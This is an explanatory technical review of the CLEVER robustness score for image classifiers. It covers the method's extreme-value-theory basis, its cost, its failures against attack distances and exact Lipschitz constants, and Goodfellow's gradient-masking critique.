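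The shape parameter c depends on how rare samples near the endpoint are. If the probability of landing within t of the endpoint is proportional to t^c, the typical gap between the maximum of a batch of n samples and the endpoint shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/c). Halving the gap takes twice as many samples when c = 1 and 1,024 times as many when c = 10. Extrapolation is therefore most attractive when c is large, but the samples then provide the least information about the endpoint.

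### The algorithm and its cost

For an image x and one rival class, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Compute the margin g(x), and choose the dual norm for the norm of interest.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius 5 around x.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point, and take its dual norm.
4. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 batch maxima.
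6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed values most probable.
7. Divide g(x) by the fitted endpoint a. The score is the result or 5, whichever is smaller.

This gives a targeted score, an estimate for one wrong class. If the margin is 2 and the fitted endpoint is 8, for example, the targeted score is 0.25. For the untargeted score, the algorithm repeats the procedure for every wrong class and takes the smallest result. If another wrong class has a margin of 3 and an endpoint of 20, its score is 0.15, so the untargeted score is at most 0.15.

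One targeted CLEVER score requires 512,000 gradients, more than nine times the average that Rony and colleagues recorded for the C&W attack on MNIST and 512 times the number their own attack needs for 1,000 steps. But a computer can process many of CLEVER's points at once because they don't depend on one another, while an attack has to finish each step before it starts the next.

Weng and colleagues timed the method on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card with three ImageNet networks. A batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet, 5.0 on ResNet-50 and 8.9 on Inception-v3. At those speeds, 500 batches take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes per image and rival class. The team found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a score similar to that from 500, which cuts the time to between 2 and 15 minutes.

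Covering every rival class takes much more computation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted score on ResNet-50 with 500 batches would take about 29 days per image if each rival had its own run. For ImageNet, Weng and colleagues therefore calculated only targeted scores, for a random class, the least likely class and the runner-up. A targeted score covers only the chosen class, so if another class is closer, the score can be well above the minimal adversarial distance even when the estimate for the chosen class is perfect.

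### The earlier method of Wood and Zhang

Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory to estimate Lipschitz constants in 1996. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), their procedure draws random pairs of points and computes the slope for each pair, which is the difference in the function's value divided by the distance between the points. It then keeps the steepest slope in each batch of pairs and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. CLEVER has the same overall structure but uses gradients instead of slopes between pairs.

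Wood and Zhang considered only functions of one input, where it matters little whether we sample gradients or slopes between random points. With thousands of inputs, the choice matters a great deal. If the margin is linear, for example, a single gradient gives its Lipschitz constant exactly, but the slope between two random points captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the line between them. In 3,072 dimensions that part is typically about 1/55 of the whole. Even the steepest slope among 512,000 random pairs would usually be less than a tenth of the Lipschitz constant, so the resulting distance would be more than ten times too large.

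Weng and colleagues tested Wood and Zhang's method on a CIFAR-10 network with random target classes. It gave an average l2 distance of 2.5, although the C&W attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.37.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) includes a worst-case analysis of estimates from slopes between n random points. The probability of missing the true constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

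3 exp(−nκδ^(2d − 1)),

where d is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on d. To keep the same guarantee with half the tolerance, one needs 2^(2d − 1) times as many points. That is twice as many for a function of one input, but 2^6143 times as many for a CIFAR-10 image. A particular function may need far fewer, but the guarantee is of no practical use for images.

Using gradients avoids the loss from random directions, but some of the sampled points still have to lie where the function is steep.

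### Does extreme value theory justify the estimate?

The proof above gives a guarantee only with the true L or a larger value, not with a statistical estimate like CLEVER's, although Weng and colleagues list "strong theoretical guarantees" among the method's advantages. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* likewise describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice, but without formal certificates.

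The remaining question is whether extreme value theory justifies trusting the estimate. The problems below are deduced from the paper's assumptions and parameters, not found by experiment.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the gradient norm has a finite maximum within the ball, and this is the only one of the three families with a finite upper endpoint. But samples with a finite maximum can also lead to a Gumbel limit. Suppose a quantity Y lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that it exceeds y is

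exp(−y / (1 − y)).

Values close to 1 are possible but extremely rare. As the batches grow, the rescaled maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, even though Y can never exceed 1. In batches of 1,024, the median maximum is about 0.88, and the largest of 512,000 samples is typically about 0.93. A reverse Weibull distribution with an endpoint near 0.94 fits these batch maxima so closely that nobody could tell from the data that the endpoint is too low. Using it in place of L would make the estimated distance about 6% too large.

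This also limits what a test of fit can show. Weng and colleagues compared their batch maxima with the fitted curves using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted distributions. The mismatch was not significant for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network, norm and target. In the example above, 500 maxima would usually pass the same test despite the wrong endpoint, because the test compares the curves only where there are data, and the endpoint lies beyond the data. Standard p-values for this test also assume that the curve's parameters were fixed in advance. Estimating the parameters from the same data makes the fit look better than it is, unless the p-values are corrected.

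### Networks whose gradients take only a few values

A theorem in the appendix of the CLEVER paper raises a more basic problem. It concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off across a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs and three units, for example, three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions. Within a region the same units stay on, so the margin is linear and its gradient is constant. With U units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

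C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d),

where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. The gradient norm can therefore take only a finite number of values. The theorem describes its distribution function as piecewise linear, but the proof shows that it is piecewise constant, rising in jumps at those values.

Let p > 0 be the share of the ball in which the gradient norm takes its largest value. The maximum of n samples equals this value with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The maxima therefore concentrate on that value, and no shifting or rescaling can make their distribution converge to a Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem requires such convergence, so it doesn't justify fitting any of the three.

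In practice, the result depends on the size of the steepest region. If it fills 1% of the ball, nearly every batch of 1,024 points includes it, and the largest sample gives L exactly without any fitting. But if it fills a billionth of the ball, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands in it is about 0.05%. When none does, the batch maxima all come from other regions, and the steepness of the missed region can't be inferred from them.

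Deeper ReLU networks also divide the input space into a finite number of linear regions, so the same argument applies to them. They can have so many regions that the sampled gradient norms look continuous, which may explain why smooth curves fit the norms well.

Smooth networks, such as those with softplus units, can satisfy the theorem's condition, but their maximum gradient norm can be hard to estimate from samples. Suppose the gradient norm has a single highest point in the ball and falls off quadratically around it. For a sample's gradient norm to come within t of the maximum, the sample has to land within a distance proportional to √t of that point. This has probability proportional to t^(d/2), so the reverse Weibull shape c is d/2, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image. Halving the gap between the largest sampled norm and the true maximum would then take about 2^1536 times as many samples.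 A reverse Weibull distribution with such a large c is also almost identical to a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint, so CLEVER cannot reliably estimate the endpoint from 500 batch maxima.

### Where the samples fall

Even a perfect fit describes only the places that the samples reach. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The volume within distance r of the centre is proportional to r^d, so the share of a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 5 that lies within 4.99 of the image is

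(4.99 / 5)^3072 ≈ 0.002.

About 99.8% of CLEVER's uniform samples are between 4.99 and 5 away from the input in l2 distance, and the closest of 512,000 samples is typically about 4.98 away. The C&W attack fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks with average l2 changes of about 0.15 to 0.17, so CLEVER measures slopes at roughly 30 times that distance from the input.

A typical sample is the original image with random noise added to every pixel. At a distance of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per pixel on MNIST, 0.09 per colour value on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet. The same distance can thus mean heavy noise on MNIST but barely visible noise on ImageNet.

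Sampling so far from the image can make the score too low or too high. If the margin is steeper far away than nearby, L will be larger than necessary and the score too low, as in the x² − 1 example with R = 5. The score will be too high if the margin is steepest near the image, where almost no samples land. Suppose the margin is 1 at the image, falls by 10 per unit of distance in every direction until distance 0.12, and then rises by 0.1 per unit. The minimal adversarial distance is 0.1. The probability that a uniform sample in the 3,072-dimensional ball lands within 0.12 of the image is less than 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰⁰, so in practice the slope is 0.1 at every sample. Dividing the margin by this slope gives 10, and the cap reduces the score to 5, which is 50 times the minimal adversarial distance.

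A smaller radius would bring the samples closer to the image, but the score cannot exceed the radius. One could run CLEVER at several radii and keep the highest score, as Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem allows when L is exact. This is risky when L is estimated, because the highest score may come from the radius at which the samples underestimated L the most.

Weng and colleagues suggest starting with a few batches and doubling the number until the score stops changing much. This is a sensible check on random variation between batches, but it cannot reveal a steep region near the image, because every new batch samples the same thin shell.

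## How accurate are CLEVER's estimates where they can be checked?

A CLEVER score can be wrong for two reasons. The sampled gradients may give a wrong value for the local Lipschitz constant L, and even with the correct L, the bound may be far below the minimal adversarial distance. An attack can show that a score is too high by finding an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score. Checking whether a score is too low, or whether L is right, requires exact values, which researchers can compute only for very small networks.

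### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the same four designs: a network with one hidden layer of softplus units, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two versions of that convolutional network, one with defensive distillation and one with bounded ReLUs, which have a maximum output as well as a minimum. The other three were the ImageNet networks ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

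For comparison, they ran the C&W attack and the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which repeatedly moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction makes an error more likely. They left out images the network already misclassified, and both attacks succeeded on all the others. The table gives averages over 100 test images per dataset for untargeted attacks and scores, with the attack figures taken from the stronger attack for each norm.

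| Network | C&W, l2 | CLEVER, l2 | I-FGSM, l-infinity | CLEVER, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
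| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

All the average scores are below the attacks' average distances, as they should be for a lower bound. Weng and colleagues concluded that CLEVER agrees well with the robustness that attacks indicate, and that it gives a rough idea of how small a change the best possible attack would need. But the ratio of score to attack distance varies too widely for a fixed factor to convert one into the other. The average score is between 28% and 87% of C&W's distance in l2, and about 8% to 31% of I-FGSM's in l-infinity.

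A large gap between the score and an attack's distance may mean either that a stronger attack exists, as Weng and colleagues suggest, or that the score is too low.

CLEVER scores and C&W distances did not always move in the same direction when a defence was added. Distillation raised both measures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and bounded ReLUs lowered both on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, bounded ReLUs raised the l2 CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833 while the C&W distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337. The disagreement was larger for attacks aimed at the least likely class, where the score rose from 1.257 to 3.312 while the C&W distance hardly changed, from 2.377 to 2.349.

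### Scores above known adversarial examples

The score of 3.312 is not just surprising but impossible for a valid lower bound, because C&W found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.349 for the same images and target classes. In the targeted tests, which used 500 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, the average l2 score exceeded C&W's average distance in 5 of 33 comparisons:

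| Network | Target class | C&W | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

The one failure in l-infinity was narrow and again involved the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class. CLEVER's average was 0.014 and I-FGSM's was 0.013.

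If every score were a valid lower bound, no score could exceed the attack's distance for the same image, so the average score could not exceed the average distance. When it does, some of the scores must be too high. In the first row, the average excess is 0.963. CLEVER caps its scores at 5, so no image can contribute an excess of more than 5, and at least 19% of the images must have scores that are too high. The same calculation gives at least 6% for the CIFAR-10 network.

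The networks with one hidden layer show another problem. On CIFAR-10, CLEVER's average score was 0.620 for the least likely class, 0.597 for a random class and 0.599 for the runner-up, while C&W's distances for the same targets were 1.123, 0.673 and 0.262. By C&W's measure, the runner-up was about four times closer than the least likely class, but CLEVER scored them almost equally. Both networks use softplus units, so ReLU's kinks cannot be the cause.

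Individual CLEVER scores can be invalid even when their average is below the attack's average distance. For Inception-v3 with random targets, CLEVER averaged 0.466 and the C&W distance averaged 0.595, but the score exceeded the distance on 23% of the images. This share was 25% when the target was the least likely class and 15% when it was the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it was at most 4%.

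Weng and colleagues note that the scores on Inception-v3 were usually too high by only a fairly small amount. The small size of the errors matters if the aim is to estimate a typical distance, but a lower bound has to hold for the particular image being scored. A user can't tell which scores are too high without running an attack, which CLEVER was supposed to make unnecessary.

These percentages are minimums, because C&W can miss closer adversarial examples. Rony and colleagues later found l2 distances on ImageNet that were 23% smaller than C&W's on average. A similar reduction here would lower the Inception-v3 average for random targets to about 0.46, about the same as CLEVER's. I-FGSM exposed no failures on the ImageNet networks, but its l2 distances were several times larger than C&W's, so it was a much weaker test.

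### Why the goodness-of-fit test missed the failures

For the l2 norm, the fitted reverse Weibull curves passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for every image on Inception-v3 and on both networks with one hidden layer. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, they passed for 93% to 98% of the images. The test therefore gave little or no warning on the networks where CLEVER's scores were wrong.

Testing each curve on the same maxima used to fit it probably made the test too lenient. At the 5% significance level, a correct curve chosen in advance should fail by chance on about 5% of images, but on most of the 11 networks fewer than 1% failed.

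The test also cannot detect a steep region that contains none of the samples. If such a region fills a billionth of the ball, there is about a 99.95% chance that none of 512,000 samples will land in it.

Checking whether the score changes with more batches would have helped in one case, the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, which was the only network whose score changed noticeably. The scores for the networks with one hidden layer barely changed, even though some were too high.

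### Comparison with exact and certified distances

A few months after the CLEVER paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two methods that prove lower bounds. It compared these bounds with CLEVER's estimates and, on small networks, with exact distances.

The first method, Fast-Lin, works as follows:

1. Choose a radius and compute a range [l, u] for the input to each ReLU over all allowed changes.
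2. If the range is entirely positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged. If it is entirely negative, the unit outputs zero.
3. If the range includes both signs, enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 3, the output for an input y lies between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75.
4. Combine these lines through the layers to get a linear function that the margin cannot fall below. Its minimum over the ball has a simple formula that uses the dual norm.
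5. If the minimum is positive, no adversarial example exists within the radius. Use binary search to find the largest radius for which this works.

The other method, Fast-Lip, uses the same formula as CLEVER but replaces the estimate of L with a proved upper limit. Each uncertain ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1. Fast-Lip finds the most extreme value each entry of the gradient could take under any combination of these slopes, then computes the norm of those extremes. Different entries may reach their extremes under different combinations, so this norm is often much larger than L, but never smaller. Dividing the margin by this norm gives a certified lower bound, again capped at the radius of the ball.

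Reluplex computed the exact distances, but it was practical only for MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. On the three-layer network, it still took 4.7 to 12.6 hours per image, while Fast-Lin took about 6 milliseconds. The table gives average l-infinity distances for 100 images.

| Network and target class | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Exact | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, runner-up | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
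| Two layers, random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Two layers, least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Three layers, runner-up | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Three layers, random | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Three layers, least likely | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

CLEVER's average is between 53% and 57% of the exact distance in every row. Weng and colleagues describe this as close to the true minimum, but C&W's averages are much closer, at 4% to 19% above the exact distance. The large gaps between CLEVER and C&W on these networks therefore come mostly from CLEVER's underestimates and are not evidence that a much stronger attack exists.

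CLEVER's steady ratio to the exact distance is encouraging for comparing similar networks. However, the paper gives only averages, so some individual scores may have exceeded the exact distance, as some exceeded the distance found by the C&W attack on Inception-v3.

Reluplex could not provide exact distances in l2, but a slower proof method based on optimisation gave a higher average lower bound than CLEVER in four of the six cases. On the two-layer network with random targets, for example, it proved an average bound of 0.918, while CLEVER estimated 0.843. The proved bounds are guaranteed, unlike CLEVER's estimates, and took between 20 and 60 seconds per image in these four cases.

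CLEVER's advantage appears on larger networks, where the proofs become weak. These are average l-infinity distances for random targets on networks with 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer:

| Network | Best proved bound | CLEVER | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 0.0339 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, four layers | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, five layers | 0.0017 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 |
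| CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.0013 | 0.0112 | 0.0218 |

CLEVER's estimates stay between 51% and 70% of the distance found by the C&W attack, while the proved lower bound falls to about 5% of that distance on the six-layer network. The true average minimal distance for that network could be anywhere between 0.0009 and 0.0187, so we can't tell from these figures whether CLEVER's estimate of 0.0131 is accurate.

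Even a loose proven lower bound can settle some comparisons between networks. For an adversarially trained three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, Fast-Lin gave a proven lower bound of 0.173 on the average l-infinity distance for random targets. The C&W attack found adversarial examples for an undefended network of the same design at an average distance of 0.148. This is strong evidence that the training increased the true distances, regardless of how well any attack worked on the trained network. A higher CLEVER score could not support the same conclusion, because both scores might be wrong.

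### Checking the Lipschitz constant

A score below the true distance does not show that CLEVER estimated L correctly. Suppose the true distance is 1 and the correct L gives a bound of 0.35. If the estimate of L is 37% too low, the score is 0.35 / 0.63, or about 0.56, which is below the true distance only because the correct bound was so loose. If the correct bound had been 0.8, the same error would have given a score of about 1.27, which is above the true distance.

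*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) checked L directly. Its method, LipMIP, extends the mixed-integer programs that Tjeng and colleagues used to compute exact distances. Those programs have variables that record which ReLUs are on. The gradient depends on the same information, so LipMIP uses these variables to describe the gradient as well, and the solver finds the largest gradient norm within a region. The method covers the l1 and l-infinity norms and takes exponential time in the worst case.

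One test used 20 networks with 60 hidden units each, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For each network, Jordan and Dimakis measured L in 20 l-infinity balls of radius 0.1. The other test used 20 small networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, and covered the whole input range from 0 to 1. The table shows the average errors in L.

| Method | Error on digits | Error on synthetic data | Time per estimate on digits |
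|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | −42% | −33% | 0.33 s |
| CLEVER, 512,000 random gradients | −37% | +28% | 20.6 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 0 | 69 s |

On the digits, underestimating L by 37% makes the distance bound about 1.6 times (1 / 0.63) as large as it should be. CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as plain sampling and took about 60 times as long, but reduced the average error by only five percentage points. A fitted endpoint cannot be lower than the observed maxima, so the largest of the 512,000 sampled gradients must also have been at least 37% too low on average.

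On the synthetic data, CLEVER instead overestimated L. No sampled gradient norm can exceed the true L, so the error came entirely from extrapolating beyond the samples. The overestimate makes the distance bound about 22% too small, which is safe but inaccurate. Extrapolation raised the estimate of L too little on one dataset and too much on the other, and a user who doesn't know the true L can't tell which has happened.

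Fast-Lip's errors are larger than CLEVER's, but it never overestimates the distance bound. On the digits, its value of L gives a bound about 39% too small, and it ran in a ten-thousandth of CLEVER's time.

These experiments test the estimate of L, not the scores in the 2018 paper, which used a radius of 5. The steepest region is easier to miss in a larger ball, but a larger ball can also contain more regions that are equally steep, so the 37% error may not apply to those scores.

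### A large outlier and the effect of rounding

In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) computed Lipschitz constants with interval arithmetic. This replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. Their method repeatedly divides the input region and discards parts that cannot contain the steepest slope.

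For ReLU networks with one input, trained to fit eleven data points, CLEVER's average error against the validated constants was around −1% over the interval from −5 to 5. This is much better than on the digits, but the task is also much easier, because a feasible number of random points can densely cover an interval but not a ball with hundreds of dimensions.

Even in one dimension, CLEVER occasionally failed badly. For a network with 3,000 hidden units, trained for 251 passes through the training data, it estimated a constant of about 127, when the true value was 2.4456. An estimate 52 times too high makes the distance bound 52 times too small, so the network appears far more fragile than it is. Zhou and colleagues note that randomness in training can produce real jumps in the constant, so only a validated method could show that this jump was false.

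The samples could not have contained a slope of 127, so the fitted curve must have produced it. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, a 2025 paper on network errors, may help explain how. It reports that standard extreme-value fits often fail to give a finite endpoint even when one should exist in theory. CLEVER allows only reverse Weibull curves, which always have a finite endpoint, so it returns one even when the data give almost no information about where it is.

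Zhou and colleagues also found a case in which methods with proven guarantees were less accurate than CLEVER. In a network with two inputs and two hidden units, they chose a region of radius 10⁻⁷ where the boundaries of both units cross. The true constant was 0.323. LipMIP, Fast-Lip and a related method all returned 0.041 (87% too low), while CLEVER returned 0.282 (13% too low). The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the programs used floating-point numbers, and rounding made them miss the steepest part of the region.

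This region was chosen to produce errors, and the errors disappeared as the radius grew. They probably did not affect Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, which used much larger regions. On an MNIST network with a radius of 0.001, all of these methods, including CLEVER, were correct to within 0.0001%. This is weak evidence of CLEVER's accuracy, because the interval method showed that the gradient's norm was constant throughout the region, so a single sample would have given the correct answer.

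### Why no fast estimator is reliable on every network

CLEVER needs an upper limit on L, but sampling alone cannot establish one. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes this point for functions in general and notes that samples can support only a lower confidence bound.

A program can also examine the network's weights, as Fast-Lip does, but Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of L for every ReLU network. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The theorem covers the l1 and l-infinity norms and assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time to solve.

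More precisely, if d is the size of the network's description, no such algorithm can always get within a factor of order

d^(1 − c)

of the true constant, for any fixed c above zero. For a sense of scale, with c = 0.1 and d equal to one million, this expression is about 250,000. The proof relates L to the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate.

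Jordan and Dimakis describe the result as applying to deterministic algorithms, whereas CLEVER uses random samples. But a fast random method that reliably approximated L would also give a fast random method for the graph problem, which most computer scientists consider just as unlikely. We should therefore expect any fast estimator to be badly wrong on some networks. The theorem does not show how common these networks are, and L may be much easier to estimate for trained networks than in the worst case.

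The minimal distance is hard to estimate even for methods that avoid L. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimal l1 distance of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of about ln n, which is roughly 9 for 10,000 neurons. This limit applies to attacks as well as proofs, because if an attack always came within a factor of 9 of the minimum, dividing its distance by 9 would give a lower bound that is also within a factor of 9.

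### How recent papers treat CLEVER

Some recent work compares CLEVER with other scores instead of exact distances. For example, *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 models by several measures and finds that one of its own produces the same order as CLEVER and another the same order as C&W. Such agreement can show that a score requiring less computation might replace CLEVER, but not that either score is accurate.

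Papers also differ on whether CLEVER's lower bound is guaranteed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that CLEVER only approximates a lower bound statistically and is therefore not sound. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) uses a related score to predict how much computation attacks will need, and does not present it as a certified radius. But *RDI* (2025), which proposes another robustness score, lists CLEVER among methods that provide provable lower bounds.

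## Can gradient masking make CLEVER report robustness that is not there?

Gradient masking can make an attack return a distance far above the true minimum. CLEVER runs no attack, but it relies on gradients, so Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance too. His starting point is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Attacks tend to overestimate the minimal distance, and a score that can also be too high doesn't solve that problem.

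Goodfellow's paper is a short theoretical argument. Goodfellow ran no attacks or other experiments, although *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* credits the paper with examples of successful attacks that CLEVER failed to reflect.

### A staircase in front of a fragile network

Goodfellow takes a network that is easy to fool and puts a rounding step in front of it. The step replaces each pixel value x with

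h(x) = ceil(cx) / c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, for example, the values 0.500 and 0.501 both become 128/255. The graph of h is a staircase that is flat except where it jumps.

Pixels in stored images are usually already multiples of 1/255, so the rounding changes neither these images nor the network's outputs on them. An adversarial example stored in the same format still fools the network. The rounding can even make the network more fragile, because a stored pixel sits exactly at the edge of its step, where even a tiny increase raises it by a full 1/255.

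CLEVER's random samples almost never land exactly on a jump, so the gradient is zero at every sample. With a margin of 2, an estimate of 0.01 for the Lipschitz constant L would give 200, which the cap at the sampling radius R reduces to 5, and any smaller estimate gives 5 as well. An estimate of zero therefore produces the highest score CLEVER can give. (Fitting a curve to 500 identical zeros is a degenerate problem, so some programs might stop with an error instead.)

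Placing the staircase in front of the ordinary convolutional MNIST network from the 2018 experiments would raise its average l2 CLEVER score from 0.72 to 5, although the C&W attack had fooled that network at an average distance of 1.5.

### How narrow the ramps must be

One objection is that CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose slope is bounded, and so excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, the slope is 1/δ on the ramp and zero elsewhere. An ordinary ReLU network can implement this function, because the difference between two ReLUs makes one ramp. Covering 255 steps for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would take about 400,000 units.

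A random pixel value misses the ramps with probability 1 − δ. However, a sampled image has many pixels, and a single pixel on a ramp is generally enough to give a non-zero gradient. If δ is 0.001, about 54% of sampled MNIST images have at least one pixel on a ramp. CLEVER also draws 512,000 images, which makes

784 × 512,000 ≈ 401 million

pixel values. For the expected number of hits to be below one, δ must be less than about 2.5 in a billion. Even at that value, the chance of at least one hit is 63%, and reducing it to 1% takes ramps another hundred times narrower. Larger images need narrower ramps still. The threshold is about 0.64 in a billion for CIFAR-10 and 0.013 in a billion for ImageNet.

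Wider ramps do not hide the network's fragility. In Goodfellow's illustration, ramps are a fifth as wide as a step, so about 157 pixels of each sampled MNIST image lie on ramps, where the slope is 5. This multiplies the typical l2 norm of the gradient by about √5, so the score falls to less than half its original value. With very narrow ramps, a single pixel landing on a ramp would usually make the measured slope hundreds of millions of times too steep and push the score almost to zero.

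The ramps prove Goodfellow's theoretical point that Lipschitz continuity alone cannot make a finite sample reliable, because for any number of samples, ramps can be narrow enough for all the samples to miss them. But the example is extreme. At δ = 2.5 in a billion, each ramp is about 10⁻¹¹ wide on the pixel scale, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Most ramps would contain no number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the network would behave like the original staircase.

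The plain staircase is the more practical concern because a designer can create one just by rounding the input, and CLEVER fails on it no matter how many samples it takes. CLEVER's theory excludes such functions, but the algorithm doesn't check for them.

### Rounding errors and missing warnings

Goodfellow also argues that no network on a real computer meets CLEVER's assumptions. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the output of any non-constant function changes in small jumps.

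The notes to *CLEVER*, the code published by huanzhang12, reject this argument and call Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". They point out that software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation. For example, it returns 2x for x², even though the stored values of x² rise in tiny jumps. The notes are right that ordinary rounding does not by itself make gradients vanish.

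Goodfellow's more specific example is harder to dismiss. A sigmoid unit outputs a value s between 0 and 1, and the slope of its S-shaped curve is s(1 − s). At an input of 20, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero, even with automatic differentiation.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a similar failure in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. For a toy network with tiny weights, that certifier computed Lipschitz constants of zero, when the correct limit was about 7.3 × 10⁻¹². The network's prediction flips when its single input changes sign, so it is not robust near zero.

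Rounding errors can also undermine formal proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about a trained network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. None of these results concerns CLEVER directly, but they support Goodfellow's warning that a theoretically sound method can give wrong results when implemented in software.

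His last point is that someone who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the model is robust or the gradients are uninformative. Complete masking does leave a clue, because every score then equals the cap. In l-infinity, a score of 5 can't be right, since changing each pixel by at most 1 can turn any picture into any other.

Partial masking is more dangerous. Suppose the rounding step is replaced by

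0.3x + 0.7h(x).

Stored images still pass through unchanged, but the gradients shrink to about 30% of their former size. A score of 0.72 becomes 2.4, which is well below the cap and looks reasonable. The goodness-of-fit test would not detect the change, because multiplying all the batch maxima by 0.3 does not affect how well a reverse Weibull curve fits them.

### The authors' reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (October 2018) that such concerns "can be safely eliminated", and gave a separate answer for each of three kinds of masking.

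The first kind of gradient masking is saturation in the final step that turns the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities, as in defensive distillation. CLEVER avoids it by using the logits. Multiplying the logits by 80 also multiplies the margin and its gradient by 80, so the CLEVER score stays the same. The 2018 experiments support this, since the distilled networks' average CLEVER scores stayed far below the cap. But using logits does not help when sigmoid units inside the network saturate, which was Goodfellow's example.

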